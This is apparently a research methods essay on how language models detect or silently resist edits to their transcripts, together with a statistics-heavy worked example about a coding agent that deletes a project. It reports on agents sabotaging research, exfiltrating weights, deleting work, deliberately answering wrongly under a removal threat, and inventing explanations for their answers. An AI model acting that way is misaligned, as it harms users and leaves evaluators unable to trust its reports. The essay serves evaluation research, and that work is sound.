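The last row follows from how resampling works. Suppose the model has some rule for flagging a turn as foreign, and the rule wrongly flags a share q of the turns the model writes after a given prefix. A turn resampled after that prefix comes from the same distribution, so the rule also flags it at rate q. This holds whichever cues the rule combines.

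Selecting turns by meaning weakens the guarantee. If the model's false-alarm rate is q, the share of selected turns it flags can be as high as q divided by the share of turns the researcher keeps. The same limit applies to any on-policy filter. For example, if q is 1% and the researcher keeps only calm turns, which make up 20% of samples, the model would flag at most 5% of them. If only 1% of samples are calm, the limit rises to 100% and offers no protection. The model may flag a very rare calm turn that it wrote as readily as one typed by a person.

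Repeated selection can add up in the same way. If a fifth of Gemma's possible replies are calm at each turn, then without selection Gemma would stay calm for seven turns in about one in 78,000 conversations (0.2⁷). Each selected reply would be a plausible continuation of the text before it, but the whole conversation would be very unusual for Gemma.

The guarantee also requires the researcher to keep any reasoning that came with the new turn and to let the model write everything after it.

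## How often models notice edits, and what they do then

A model may have the cues it needs to recognise an edit and still not use them. Wang and colleagues measured how often models use these cues, first with short questions about everyday preferences and then with transcripts of agents at work. A few months earlier, Africa, Souly and colleagues had described the ability to recognise edits in *Prefill awareness* as inconsistent, shallow and rarely expressed in ordinary conversation.

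### A test with harmless preferences

If a researcher prefills a wish to take over the world and the model disavows it, the model may have recognised that it didn't write the text, or it may just be refusing to say such things. Wang and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by asking about minor preferences, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. GPT-5 wrote 3,000 questions, and about half remained after the team removed duplicates. They asked each model seven versions of each question and kept the questions for which that model made the same choice every time. Claude Opus 4.5 had 652 such questions, and eight models had enough for the test.

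The team then inserted text that argued for one of the two options:

- **Thinking.** The model's reasoning leans towards the option and breaks off mid-sentence. Closed models don't accept prefilled reasoning, so the team put the text inside a visible thinking tag at the start of the reply.
- **Direct answer.** The first 15 to 30 words of the reply commit to the option.
- **Past turn.** A complete earlier reply chooses the option, and the user then asks for one final answer.

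Some prefills argued for the option the model already preferred, and others argued for the opposite one. In the main experiment, the tested model had written the prefills itself when instructed to argue for a given option. The prefills were probably close to its usual style, but they were off-policy because the model wouldn't have argued that way without the instructions.

After the model responded, the researchers asked it whether any of its earlier text had come from someone else. It had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first, and "not me" counted as detection. GPT-5 separately judged whether the model's final answer departed from the position in the prefill. A departure counted as resistance even if the model only hedged.

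### How often models said "not me"

When the prefill opposed its preference, Claude Opus 4.5 detected about 34% of thinking prefills, 35% of direct answers and 9% of past turns. It never flagged an unedited transcript. Wang and colleagues combine the two kinds of result into one score:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of edited transcripts flagged + share of unedited transcripts accepted)

Opus 4.5 scored between 55% and 68%, where guessing would score 50%. It rarely flagged unedited transcripts, whereas guessing would flag half of them, so in this test "not me" was very strong evidence of an edit. An answer of "me" was only weak evidence that a transcript was unedited. If half of a set of transcripts contained an edited past turn, a transcript that Opus 4.5 accepted would still have a 48% chance of being edited (0.91 / 1.91).

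Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected more edits, including 89% of thinking prefills and 66% of direct answers, and raised false alarms in at most 4% of unedited transcripts. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 almost never answered "not me". These figures don't rank the models precisely because each model had its own set of questions.

A model that rarely flags edits may still be able to tell the difference. Gemma flagged 1% of the prefills that the team rewrote entirely in capital letters, but 95.7% of those rewritten in cute internet baby talk. DeepSeek V3 flagged no more than 7.5% in any of the three absurd styles the team tried.

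Some models may be unable to answer questions about authorship. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, placed the same message in the assistant's, the user's or the system's turn and asked 25 open-weight models who had written it. Only seven recognised the messages in their own role. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 for messages in its own turn and at most 0.07 for the others. The model hadn't necessarily written the message, so this tests only whether it can report the role label. If it can't, its answers to questions about prefills are hard to interpret.

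These models also seem to use the label to determine whether they wrote a message. In all seven set-ups they edited, Li and colleagues could make a model stop claiming that it wrote a message in its own turn by changing a few directions in its activations. A model that answers "me" when asked who wrote a typed sentence may therefore be reporting where the sentence appears.

### The wording of the question

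Wang and colleagues mentioned prefill attacks by name in their question. When they asked only whether the model had written every word of its earlier turns, Opus 4.5's accuracy fell in every condition. When they let it reason before answering, it detected 95% of thinking prefills that opposed its preferences, with a balanced accuracy of 96%. For past turns, reasoning or a detailed explanation of prefilling raised its accuracy from near chance to about 70%.

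When warned in the system prompt that some of its text might not be its own, Opus 4.5 had a detection rate for opposing prefills that was 24 to 28 percentage points higher and a resistance rate that was 17 to 45 points higher. Detection rates therefore depend on the prompt as well as the model. Researchers rarely warn an agent that they have edited its transcript, so the rates with a warning are probably too high for most agent experiments. But agents usually reason before they act, which the main test did not allow.

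Wang and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 sort the reasons Opus 4.5 gave for its suspicions. For direct answers, Opus cited an unfamiliar voice in 77% of cases and claims to experiences it doesn't have, such as tasting sweets, in 57%. For past turns, it cited an unfamiliar voice in 69% and a contradiction between the earlier answer and the final one in 50%. For thinking prefills, it cited an odd structure, mainly the visible thinking tag, in 97%.

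Opus must have used something besides that tag to detect the edits, even if it rarely said so. The tag is a side effect of the method, but the unedited answers printed in the paper contain it too, and a balanced accuracy of 96% leaves room for few false alarms. The reasons a model gives for its suspicion are worth checking, but they may not be how it detected the edit.

### Detection without resistance, and the reverse

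Models that detected more prefills did not generally resist more of them. Across all eight models, three kinds of prefill and two directions, the correlation between balanced detection accuracy and the resistance rate was r = 0.08. This was calculated from at most 48 pairs of averages, so it doesn't show whether a model is more likely to resist a particular prefill when it has noticed it.

The table below shows results for Opus 4.5. Wang and colleagues report how often it only resisted or only detected. The other two columns are approximate and are calculated from its overall detection rates.

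| Opposing prefill | Detected and resisted | Only resisted | Only detected | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 24% | 25% | 11% | 40% |
| Direct answer | 7% | 12% | 28% | 53% |
| Past turn | 5% | 28% | 4% | 63% |

For direct answers, detection and resistance were almost unrelated. Opus resisted about 20% of the prefills it detected and 18% of those it didn't. The two were more closely related for thinking prefills, where it resisted 69% of those it detected and 38% of the rest. Past turns showed a similar gap. Resistance without detection was common in all conditions.

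When a model both notices an edit and resists it, the resistance may come first. The researchers asked about authorship after the model had finished its answer, so a model that had returned to its usual choice could see that its reasoning favoured one option and its answer the other. In one case, they prefilled Opus with reasoning in favour of saltwater. Opus answered "Freshwater" and later cited the contradiction as evidence of tampering. It may have noticed the edit only because it had already resisted it.

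### What sets off each response

To separate style from content, the team had four other models rephrase the prefills while keeping the same arguments and position. They then used logistic regression to estimate how much each factor changed the odds of detection. For Opus 4.5, rephrasing by another model multiplied those odds by 4.7, enough to raise a 10% chance of detection to 34%. The odds rose 5.7-fold for Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7-fold for Haiku 4.5, but Gemini 3 Flash showed no effect.

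Rephrasing had little consistent effect on resistance, which depended mostly on whether the prefill opposed the model's preference. A prefill that did so multiplied the odds of resistance by between 6.5 and 32.4 in the eight models. For Opus 4.5, which had the largest increase, this would raise a 2% chance of resistance to about 40%.

Part of this second result follows from how the team measured resistance. If a prefill supports the model's usual choice, the model can resist it only by abandoning that choice, which it had made seven times out of seven. A strong effect of direction therefore shows that the model's preferences survive the edit, but not that the model noticed the edit. In a further test with less stable preferences, Opus resisted less often, but its detection rate stayed about the same.

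When the team gave the writer of the prefills five examples of the model's ordinary answers to imitate, Opus 4.5's detection rates fell from 34% to 6%, from 35% to 0%, and from 9% to 0%. Sonnet 4.5's rate for thinking prefills fell from 89% to 4%. Resistance also fell, but by less. If a researcher rewrites "I am a failure" until the coding agent no longer objects to it, much of the agent's resistance may therefore remain.

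Resistance was often easy to overlook. In about 40% of the continuations in which Opus resisted, it gave its usual answer without acknowledging the prefill. More often it used a phrase such as "actually" or "on reflection" before changing its answer. About a quarter contained an explicit correction, but even then Opus often treated the prefill as its own mistake. For example, after a prefilled turn in favour of an open-plan office, Opus chose a private nook and explained that its first answer had leaned towards what sounds good socially.

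The gap between resistance and detection widened on more serious subjects. The team repeated the test with 331 questions about ethics and statements such as a wish for more power. Resistance to thinking prefills rose from 49% to 87% in Opus 4.5 and from 30% to 66% in Gemini 3 Flash, while Opus's balanced detection accuracy fell from 67% to 53%. Essentially none of Opus's continuations described the inserted text as not its own. The explanations they gave were a problem with the question or overthinking in the previous answer.

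A comment that leads towards deleting someone's project is more like these questions than a choice between games. The coding agent might strongly resist it without ever saying that it hadn't written the comment.

### Agents with a record of misconduct

Wang and colleagues also tested models on transcripts of serious misconduct, such as sabotaging research or copying a model's weights out of a secure system. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated 500 transcripts, and the pipeline revised them until they passed a realism check. The team cut each transcript just before a misaligned step in its last quarter, had the tested model continue, and then asked whether it had written the earlier messages. Claude Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for 88% of the transcripts.

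The 88% figure is much higher than in the preference test, but it has no control. Measuring false alarms would require transcripts in which Opus 4.5 itself did something equally bad, which are hard to obtain. Without this control, the 88% could mean that Opus 4.5 recognises text it didn't write, or that it classifies misconduct as not its own regardless of who committed it. If it also classified 88% of its own misconduct as not its own, its balanced accuracy would be 50%.

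This matters because the transcripts come from an alignment test, on which newer models usually did well. GPT-5.2 declined to continue the misconduct in about 94% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in about 92%, compared with 58% for the older Claude 3 Haiku. A model could score well because it corrects its own mistakes, recognises the history as someone else's, or suspects a test.

Opus 4.5 acknowledged in about 48% of its continuations that the earlier actions were wrong, but most models did so in fewer than 10%. Many models therefore changed course without comment, as they had in the preference test.

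### Ordinary transcripts and their giveaways

For harmless transcripts, the team could include a control. They had six models work through 50 programming problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, as well as 100 other agent tasks and 100 chats. They then showed models their own transcripts and those of other models, 17,835 in total. The Claude models didn't have to tell their own work from that of other Claude models.

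The results varied greatly with the type of transcript. With the basic question, Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 80% on the programming runs but only 50% on the other agent tasks and 52% on chats. GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern, with 41%, 73% and 74%. The wording also mattered, as the results for the programming runs show:

| Model | Basic question | No mention of insertion | Invitation to reason | Explanation of prefilling |
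|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% | 54% | 52% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 53% | 78% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 77% | 81% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 42% | 55% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 55% | 49% | 46% |

With only 50 problems, small differences in this table could be due to chance, but Opus 4.6's rise from 54% to 86% is too large for that. Opus 4.5 lost nearly all of its advantage when the question invited it to reason, although reasoning had helped it in the preference test. The best question for one kind of transcript may not work for another.

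Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a programming run as their own if it had solved the problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro said "I remember the whole thinking process" about a successful repair that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had made.

This habit can look like self-recognition. Suppose a model labels 80% of successful runs and 40% of failed runs as its own, regardless of which model produced them. If it succeeds on 70% of its own runs and other models succeed on 30% of theirs, it will label 68% of its own runs and 52% of the other models' runs as its own. Its balanced accuracy will be 58%, even though it has no ability to recognise its own work. It would also tend to label the coding agent's transcript, with its six failed repairs, as another model's work, even if nobody had edited it.

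Opus 4.6 had a different bias. It answered "not me" to programming runs almost regardless of who had written them, and to most of its own successful runs. This bias would have made its detection rate look excellent if viewed alone.

The team's software also accidentally added a clue to some transcripts. The team used Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute, which stores an identifier with each of GPT-5.2's messages. When the researchers reloaded a saved transcript and sent it to certain providers, Inspect added the identifier to the end of the message, in a tag that the model received but Inspect's transcript viewer didn't show. Opus 4.5 pointed to the tags as evidence that it hadn't written the text, since it wouldn't put hidden tracking data in a reply.

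Leaving the tags in changed Opus 4.5's attribution rate on chats by 24 percentage points. On programming runs the rate moved 8.5 points in the opposite direction, but that is a difference of only four of the 47 transcripts. Other transcript experiments can have the same problem, because saving, cutting and reloading a transcript can change its formatting even when the researcher hasn't changed the words. A model might then react to the formatting changes and appear to react to the edit.

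### Remarks nobody asked for

In most experiments on agents, researchers don't ask the model who wrote its turns. To test whether models comment on this unprompted, Wang and colleagues replaced one assistant turn in each of 198 conversations from public datasets with text from another source. They gave the same conversations to 14 models.

Several models did well when asked how likely it was that someone had replaced a given turn. The team scored them by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen replaced turn as more suspicious than a randomly chosen original one. Opus 4.6 scored 0.80, where chance is 0.50. The tested models hadn't written the rest of these conversations either, so the score reflects how well they spot a turn that doesn't match its neighbours, not how well they recognise their own writing.

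The researchers then simply asked the models to continue helping. In 38,808 continuations, fewer than 1% of any model's replies mentioned tampering, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 mentioned it at all. After a turn in which the assistant boasted of committing fraud, Opus 4.5 said that these were "not things I would actually say". Claude Sonnet 4 did not mention an irrelevant paragraph about a software tool in a conversation about Holocaust denial, but when asked directly, it put the chance that the paragraph had been tampered with at 100%.

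A model's failure to object is therefore almost no evidence that it missed the edit. Even if a model would flag a third of the edits when asked, a researcher should expect at most one unprompted remark in 100 edited runs.

In the same experiment, newer Claude models scored higher. The AUROC was 0.52 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.71 for Sonnet 4, about 0.75 for the two 4.5 models tested and 0.80 for Opus 4.6. If that trend has continued, these rates underestimate how well current Claude models such as Fable 5.2 detect edits. A researcher who uses a newer model should measure its detection rate. The past-turn version of the test is the easiest to adapt, because it doesn't require the model to continue a partly written reply.

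### Edits to the reasoning

Models seem to be worse at noticing changes to their reasoning than changes to their replies. In 2025, another team ran informal experiments on DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They told each model that they would alter its reasoning in half of the trials. They then took the first half of a piece of its reasoning, changed it and let the model continue from there.

R1 and GPT-OSS seldom noticed missing sentences. They spotted random extra or missing tokens more easily, but didn't report even large changes of this kind in more than half of the runs. The team suggests that reasoning is often so repetitive and disjointed that a gap doesn't stand out. When the team replaced the last sentence with "I'm a pirate!", R1 reported a change in 42.2% of cases and GPT-OSS in 1.4%. When the replacement was a paraphrase, both models identified the altered sentence about as well as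 random guessing would.

GPT-OSS's 1.4% may understate its ability, because the team had trouble getting across in the prompt that someone could change its reasoning. An edit that a model notices may still not affect its answer. R1 sometimes noticed the pirate sentence and wrote about why it might be there, then solved the problem correctly.

R1 also raised false alarms when it was confused. On ordinary multiple-choice questions about marketing, it wrongly reported tampering with its reasoning in 0.1% of cases. To get R1 to answer incorrectly on purpose, the team then told it that they would remove it if it performed too well, and the rate of false alarms rose to 20%. R1 often lost track of which wrong answer it meant to give and attributed its confusion to an edit. A coding agent might also wrongly report tampering when it gets contradictory test results.

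Napa and colleagues followed up with a larger study of GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B. In early tests without a warning, the models detected edits no better than chance. With a warning, they usually did only slightly better, and on two of the three sets of questions they often did no better than chance even when the entire second half of the reasoning had been removed. When told that there had been an edit and asked to find it, the models located a paraphrased or deleted step in only a few per cent of cases, but located an irrelevant inserted step in 42.5 to 89.5%.

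The models detected changes to another model's reasoning about as well as changes to their own. Napa and colleagues conclude that the models were using a general ability to spot odd reasoning. The Claude models, by contrast, relied heavily on style, but the two studies covered different models and kinds of text. Napa and colleagues couldn't include the leading closed models, and the open models that Wang and colleagues tested on preferences rarely detected anything either.

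A model may follow an edit without noticing it, and then fail to explain its answer correctly. In the list experiments from *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, one version of the inserted thought gave an absurd reason, such as hatred of humans, for leaving out a famous name. Three open models included the name in over 99% of answers without the insertion and in 8 to 26% with it. When the researchers asked why the name was missing, the models mentioned the inserted reason in 1 to 18% of cases and otherwise made up another explanation. When the inserted reason was more plausible, they mentioned it in 14 to 71% of cases. Asking an agent why it acted is therefore a poor way to find out whether an edit influenced it.

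### Why silent resistance does more damage

Suppose a researcher prefills "I am a failure" in the coding agent's turn and compares the deletion rate with the rate after a neutral sentence. If the agent says it didn't write the comment, the researcher knows something has gone wrong and can report those runs separately. But if the agent returns to its usual behaviour without mentioning the edit, the researcher can't distinguish the run from one in which the agent accepted the comment and the comment had no effect.

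Let ρ be the share of runs in which the agent resists, and assume that it then behaves as it would have without the comment. The measured effect is

measured effect = (1 − ρ) × effect when the agent accepts the comment

Suppose an agent deletes the project in 10% of runs after a neutral sentence and in 30% after self-criticism it accepts. If it resists the self-criticism 90% of the time, and then behaves as it would after the neutral sentence, the measured deletion rate is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% = 12%, an apparent effect of 2 percentage points. An agent that always accepted the self-criticism but was barely influenced by it could give the same result. More runs wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because the experiment measures only the overall effect, which depends on both how often the agent accepts the self-criticism and how much it changes the agent's behavior when accepted.

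A neutral sentence used as a placebo doesn't solve the problem, because it gives the agent nothing to resist. The distortion is also likely to be greatest for the comments that interest researchers most. In the preference experiments, models resisted inserted text more when it conflicted with a stable preference or concerned something serious, so a drastic comment could appear harmless because the agent had rejected it.

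Resistance can also make one model look safer than another, which may have happened when retrained versions of Gemma continued the original's distressed conversations.

Open detection also causes problems, because the agent may suspect a test and discarding the runs it flags can bias the result. Opus 4.5 resisted a larger share of the thinking prefills it flagged than of those it didn't, so discarding the flagged runs would leave too many in which it went along with the prefill. But the researcher can see how many runs are affected and calculate the result with and without them. Some detections do little harm anyway, since Opus followed most of the direct answers it had identified as foreign.

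Resistance isn't always a reaction to foreign text. An agent that wrote "I am a failure" itself might also recover in the next sentence, in which case its recovery after the prefill would accurately reflect its behaviour. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate resistance due to awareness from the model's ordinary tendencies. To do so, they would need to compare against runs in which the model argued for the opposite option on its own. They can get few such runs from their benchmark, because it includes only questions on which the model made the same choice every time.

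## Checks before trusting the result, with a worked example

An agent that silently resists an edit can look the same as one that accepts it but behaves no differently. No single comparison can rule out silent resistance, but researchers can test several versions of the same edit and check whether the results agree. The example below applies this check to the coding agent to find out whether its self-criticism makes it delete the project. All the figures in the example are invented.

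The agent runs on an open-weight model with its reasoning switched off, so the researcher can cut the transcript in the middle of a turn and read the probability of each token. After the sixth error, the agent wrote "I am a failure, and I keep breaking everything," then deleted the project and stopped.

### Five versions of the comment

The researcher restores the files to their state after the sixth error, puts one version of the comment in the agent's turn and lets the agent continue from there. Each version gets 100 rollouts. The five groups of runs, or arms, are:

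- **Unchanged.** The agent's original comment stays in place.
- **Placebo.** The researcher types a different self-critical sentence, "I am useless, and I ruin every file I touch."
- **Hand-written calm.** The researcher types "This test is hard, but nothing here is lost yet."
- **Resampled calm.** The agent writes the comment again, and the researcher keeps only calm versions.
- **Self-criticism removed.** The agent writes the comment again, and the researcher keeps any version without self-criticism, calm or not. If self-criticism returns in a later comment, the agent rewrites that comment too.

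For the last two arms, the agent writes the comment 2,000 times from the same prefix. Self-criticism appears in 1,400 of these comments, and 100 of the other 600 are calm. The resampled calm arm uses each calm comment once, and the removal arm uses 100 comments picked at random from all 600 without self-criticism.

The placebo keeps the self-criticism and changes only who worded it. A neutral sentence such as "I have now run this test six times" would be a poor placebo because it would also remove the self-criticism, so subtracting its result would subtract part of the effect under study. Okcu and colleagues could use a neutral sentence in their maze because they were adding text without replacing any.

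*FinPersona-Bench* (2026) also includes a placebo for added text. It gives a simulated financial agent instructions for an investing personality at the start, then repeats those instructions at every step, repeats a legal notice of the same length in the same position, or repeats nothing. A classifier reading the agent's explanations gave the intended personality a probability of 87.3% with the repeated instructions, 62.7% with the notice and 66.5% with no repetition. The content of the instructions therefore mattered, at least for the one model and scenario tested.

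A placebo also has to be at the same step as the edit. When Canale and Soulis replayed failed runs from just before the first irreversible action, the agents recovered unaided 3.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% from randomly chosen steps. Part of this gap is due to selection, since they had kept only runs that rarely recovered from just before that action, but a placebo at one step still doesn't show how often agents would recover from another.

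### Running the unchanged transcript again

The original run ended in deletion, but it is only one sample. In the unchanged arm, the agent deletes the project in 40 of 100 runs. A researcher who compared the edited arms only with the original run would assume a baseline deletion rate of 100% and overestimate how much every edit reduces deletions by 60 percentage points.

Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues dealt with the same problem in a similar test. They gave Gemma 3 27B a command it could use to delete itself if it got frustrated, then had a user repeatedly reject its answers. To label a conversation, they had Gemma write its next reply 30 times, and counted the conversation as leading to self-deletion only if the command appeared in at least 80% of the replies. They discarded conversations with mixed results, which suits a test of prediction, but a study of edits should keep them because they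 are where an edit can most easily change the outcome.

The unchanged arm also depends on restoring the files and tools correctly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a simulated environment at 24 points and restored each one five times with the same random seed. The five copies always matched each other. But when the environment's tools failed 5% of the time, the copies behaved differently from the original run at 9 of the 24 points, and when the tools failed 20% of the time, they differed at 20 of the 24. The saved state had left out the environment's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once they saved that too, every copy matched the original. The final grade was the same throughout, so comparing outcomes would have missed the problem.

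To check the coding agent's environment, the researcher can rerun the recorded commands in a fresh copy of the project and compare every result with the log. Canale and Soulis require these results to match byte for byte before they apply any intervention.

### Differences and their intervals

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for comparing two independent groups. If the deletion rates are p₁ and p₂, from n₁ and n₂ runs, the 95% interval for the difference is

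(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

The difference between the unchanged and hand-written calm arms is 0.40 − 0.22 = 0.18. Its standard error is √(0.0024 + 0.0017) = 0.064, so the 95% margin of error is about 12.6 percentage points.

| Arm | Deletions in 100 runs | Points below unchanged | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 40 | – | – |
| Placebo | 36 | 4 | −9.4 to 17.4 |
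| Hand-written calm | 22 | 18 | 5.4 to 30.6 |
| Resampled calm | 16 | 24 | 12.0 to 36.0 |
| Self-criticism removed | 24 | 16 | 3.3 to 28.7 |

The 18-point difference for the hand-written sentence reflects both a change in tone, from self-critical to calm, and a change in author, from the agent to the researcher. The placebo changes only the author, so comparing it with the hand-written sentence isolates the effect of tone. That effect is 36 − 22 = 14 points, with an interval of 1.6 to 26.4.

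The 4-point difference between the unchanged and placebo arms could easily be due to chance, so the study doesn't show that typing a sentence has any effect by itself. The 14-point figure is still the better estimate of the effect of calm, because both arms it compares contain typed text. The researcher should choose this comparison before seeing the results, to avoid picking whichever figure looks better.

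The number of comparisons also matters. The study makes five if the researcher compares each edited arm with the unchanged one and the two typed sentences with each other. The Holm correction guards against false positives by multiplying the smallest p-value by five, the next by four, and so on. The p-value for the difference between the two typed sentences is 0.027, the fourth smallest, so it doubles to 0.054, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The difference therefore counts as significant only if the researcher named it as the main comparison in advance. Canale and Soulis applied the same correction to 78 pairs of models, after which no pair differed significantly.

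For small samples, the formula's 95% intervals contain the true value slightly less than 95% of the time. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated intervals of this type for a single rate and found that only 92.5% contained the true value with 100 observations. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. Combining the Wilson intervals of the two typed arms by a standard method gives 1.4 to 26.0 points, so the choice makes little difference here. It matters much more when a rate is near zero. If an arm had no deletions in 100 runs, the usual formula would give an interval of zero width, whereas the Wilson interval would extend to 3.7%.

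The effect could be anywhere from 1 to 26 points, so the estimate of its size is imprecise. Reducing the margin of error to 5 points would take about 620 rollouts in each arm.

### When the arms agree and when they don't

The three arms without self-criticism all have fewer deletions than the unchanged arm. The agent's own calm comments reduce deletions slightly more than the typed comment, but the 6-point gap has an interval of −4.8 to 16.8, so this study doesn't show a clear difference between the two methods. Removing self-criticism without requiring calm reduces deletions by 16 points. This suggests that the self-criticism was causing deletions, and that calm wasn't simply preventing deletions that would have happened for other reasons.

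Two other explanations need checking. Comments without self-criticism might more often name a next step, such as checking the import path, and the plan could be what saves the project. The researcher can test this by comparing only comments that contain no plan. The original comment may also be unusually harmful, since the researcher chose its run because it ended in deletion. Testing 100 of the other 1,400 self-critical comments would show whether they are as harmful.

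Other results would call for different conclusions:

| Result | Possible explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| The placebo differs clearly from the unchanged arm | The agent reacts to the typed wording | Reword both typed sentences and repeat |
| Only the agent's own calm comments reduce deletions | The agent ignores or resists the typed sentence, or its own comments also contain plans | Look for reversals and compare comments without plans |
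| Only the typed calm sentence reduces deletions | The agent treats it as an instruction or suspects a test | Try other wordings and ask about authorship |
| Both calm arms reduce deletions, but removing self-criticism doesn't | Calm protects the project, but self-criticism doesn't endanger it | Compare calm comments with businesslike ones |
| No arm differs from the unchanged one | The comment has little effect, or earlier turns have already settled the outcome | Repeat the test from an earlier turn |

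### Checking the text before it goes in

The log-probability check measures how foreign a typed sentence is. *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026), a method that trains agents on edited runs, uses a version of it to filter out text that is too far from the model's own. It removes any hints that helped to produce the text, then scores the text after the original history. For a text x₁ … x_T after a prefix c, the score is

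perplexity = exp[ −(1/T) × Σ log P(xₜ | c, x₁ … xₜ₋₁) ]

A perplexity of 2 means that the model gave the tokens a geometric mean probability of one half. No fixed perplexity separates on-policy from off-policy text, so the researcher ranks the typed sentence by perplexity among comments that the model wrote at the same point.

Suppose 200 of the agent's own comments of similar length have perplexities between 1.3 and 3.2, and the original comment scores 1.8. The typed calm sentence scores 10 and the placebo 8. If the calm sentence had come from the model, it would have had only a 1 in 201 chance of scoring higher than all 200 comments, so it is almost certainly off-policy.

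The rarity of calm comments explains only a little of the difference in surprisal between the typed sentence and the original comment. Calm comments make up 5% of the samples, which adds −log 0.05, or about 3 nats, to the typed sentence's total surprisal. That is 0.25 nats per token over 12 tokens. The full difference is log(10/1.8), or about 1.7 nats per token, so most of it comes from the wording. A researcher could fix the wording by borrowing phrases from the agent's own calm comments.

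The check also shows whether the placebo is a fair match. If the placebo scored 2 and the calm sentence 10, the placebo would not reproduce the effect of reading text as foreign as the calm sentence, and the researcher would have to rewrite one of them. The average can hide a single very unlikely word, so the most surprising token is worth checking too. A familiar style doesn't guarantee that a sentence fits. The sentences that Macar and colleagues took from the same model's other runs still had much less effect than resampled ones.

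Length and format can influence the agent separately from meaning. In Gemma's conversations, self-deletion tended to come late, so Ivanova and colleagues matched their positive and negative examples on the number of turns and the length of the last message. For typed sentences, the researcher should match the number of tokens, the punctuation and the line breaks. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's proposed rules also require the same number of turns and identical tool results in every arm.

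A second placebo of a different length shows whether length affects the result. In the neutralization experiments, Gumaan repeated "Acknowledged" until the neutral reply to a failed call was as long as the error message. The estimated copying effect was 14.50 nats with the short reply and 16.64 with the long one, so the length of the error message could not explain the effect. If the coding agent's deletion rate differed noticeably between the short and long placebos, the researcher could not attribute the result to calm alone.

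The researcher should also save the exact request the harness sends to the model and compare the arms character by character. Only the comment should differ. The comparison would reveal lost spaces, missing blocks, and hidden tags like those that Inspect added to saved messages. When the cut falls mid-turn, the researcher should compare the tokens too, because the same characters can split into tokens in different ways. The unchanged arm has to go through the same saving and reloading as the others. If its request doesn't match the one in the original run, something other than the comment has changed in every arm.

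### Checking how the agent reacts

To find out whether the agent notices the typed text, the researcher runs another 50 copies of each arm and asks the agent who wrote the comment. These runs don't count towards the deletion rates, since the question could change the agent's behaviour. Wang and colleagues found that warning a model about prefills raised its detection and resistance, but also its false alarms on unedited text.

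Suppose each arm has 50 runs, and the agent answers "not me" in 2 unchanged runs, 9 placebo runs, 10 hand-written calm runs and 3 resampled calm runs. The agent is somewhat suspicious of the placebo and hand-written calm sentences, but about equally, so comparing those two arms is reasonably fair. If it instead answered "not me" in 5 placebo runs and 25 hand-written calm runs, it might be sparing the project because it suspects a test. A low rate in every arm would suggest that the agent has little suspicion, but wouldn't show whether it is silently resisting.

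Silent resistance is more likely to show up as a reversal just after the edit. A 128-character window like the one Macar and colleagues used would be too short for an agent, which may not return to its old mood until after another tool call. In this example, a reader checks the next two turns for renewed self-criticism without knowing which arm each run belongs to. The reader finds it in 31 of the 100 runs with the typed calm sentence and in 12 of the runs with the agent's own calm comments.

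The agent also reverses some of its own comments, so the gap between 31 and 12 is better evidence of resistance than the 31 alone. The gap suggests that the typed sentence loses its effect more often than the agent's own comments do, and that the 14-point effect may be an underestimate.

The agent deletes the project in 14 of the 31 runs with a reversal and in 8 of the other 69. Leaving out the runs with a reversal would give a deletion rate of 12%, but the remaining runs would probably over-represent those in which the next repair worked. The main result should therefore include all 100 runs, with the reversals reported separately.

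### One transcript or many

All 500 rollouts in this study start from the same transcript. More rollouts would give a more precise estimate of the effect of this comment, after these six errors, in this project, but they wouldn't show what the effect is in other transcripts, where the agent might have a different bug or only a few minutes left to fix it.

Miller separates the variation between the questions in a test from the randomness in a model's answers to each one. The same reasoning applies to transcripts. With n transcripts and K rollouts per arm from each,

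variance of the average effect = (variance between transcripts + variance of one pair of rollouts / K) / n

Increasing K shrinks only the second term. Suppose the true effect varies between transcripts with a standard deviation of 20 points, and deletion rates are near 30%. An estimate of the average effect across transcripts then has a margin of about 41 points if it uses 100 rollouts per arm from a single transcript. Spreading the same number of rollouts over 20 transcripts, with five per arm from each, reduces the margin to about 15 points. A researcher with only one transcript can't calculate the 41-point margin, because a single transcript gives no information about how much the effect varies between transcripts.

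Suppose the researcher repeats the study with 20 transcripts from different coding tasks and runs 100 rollouts per arm from each. The typed calm sentence reduces deletions by 50 points compared with the placebo in four transcripts, and by 5 points in the other 16. The average is again 14 points. Treating the 2,000 rollouts in each arm as independent would give an interval of about 11 to 17 points, which is much too narrow because rollouts from the same transcript tend to have similar outcomes.

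A bootstrap that resamples whole transcripts solves this problem:

1. Draw 20 transcripts at random from the 20, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep all the rollouts from each drawn transcript together, in every arm.
3. Calculate the average difference between the arms.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

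The interval is then about 7 to 23 points, nearly three times as wide. A correction of this size is realistic, since Miller found that accounting for the grouping of questions by passage made the standard error about three times larger on one reading benchmark. Okcu and colleagues had 98,310 measurements of their agent's preferred move, but these came from only 95 runs through the maze, so they resampled the runs.

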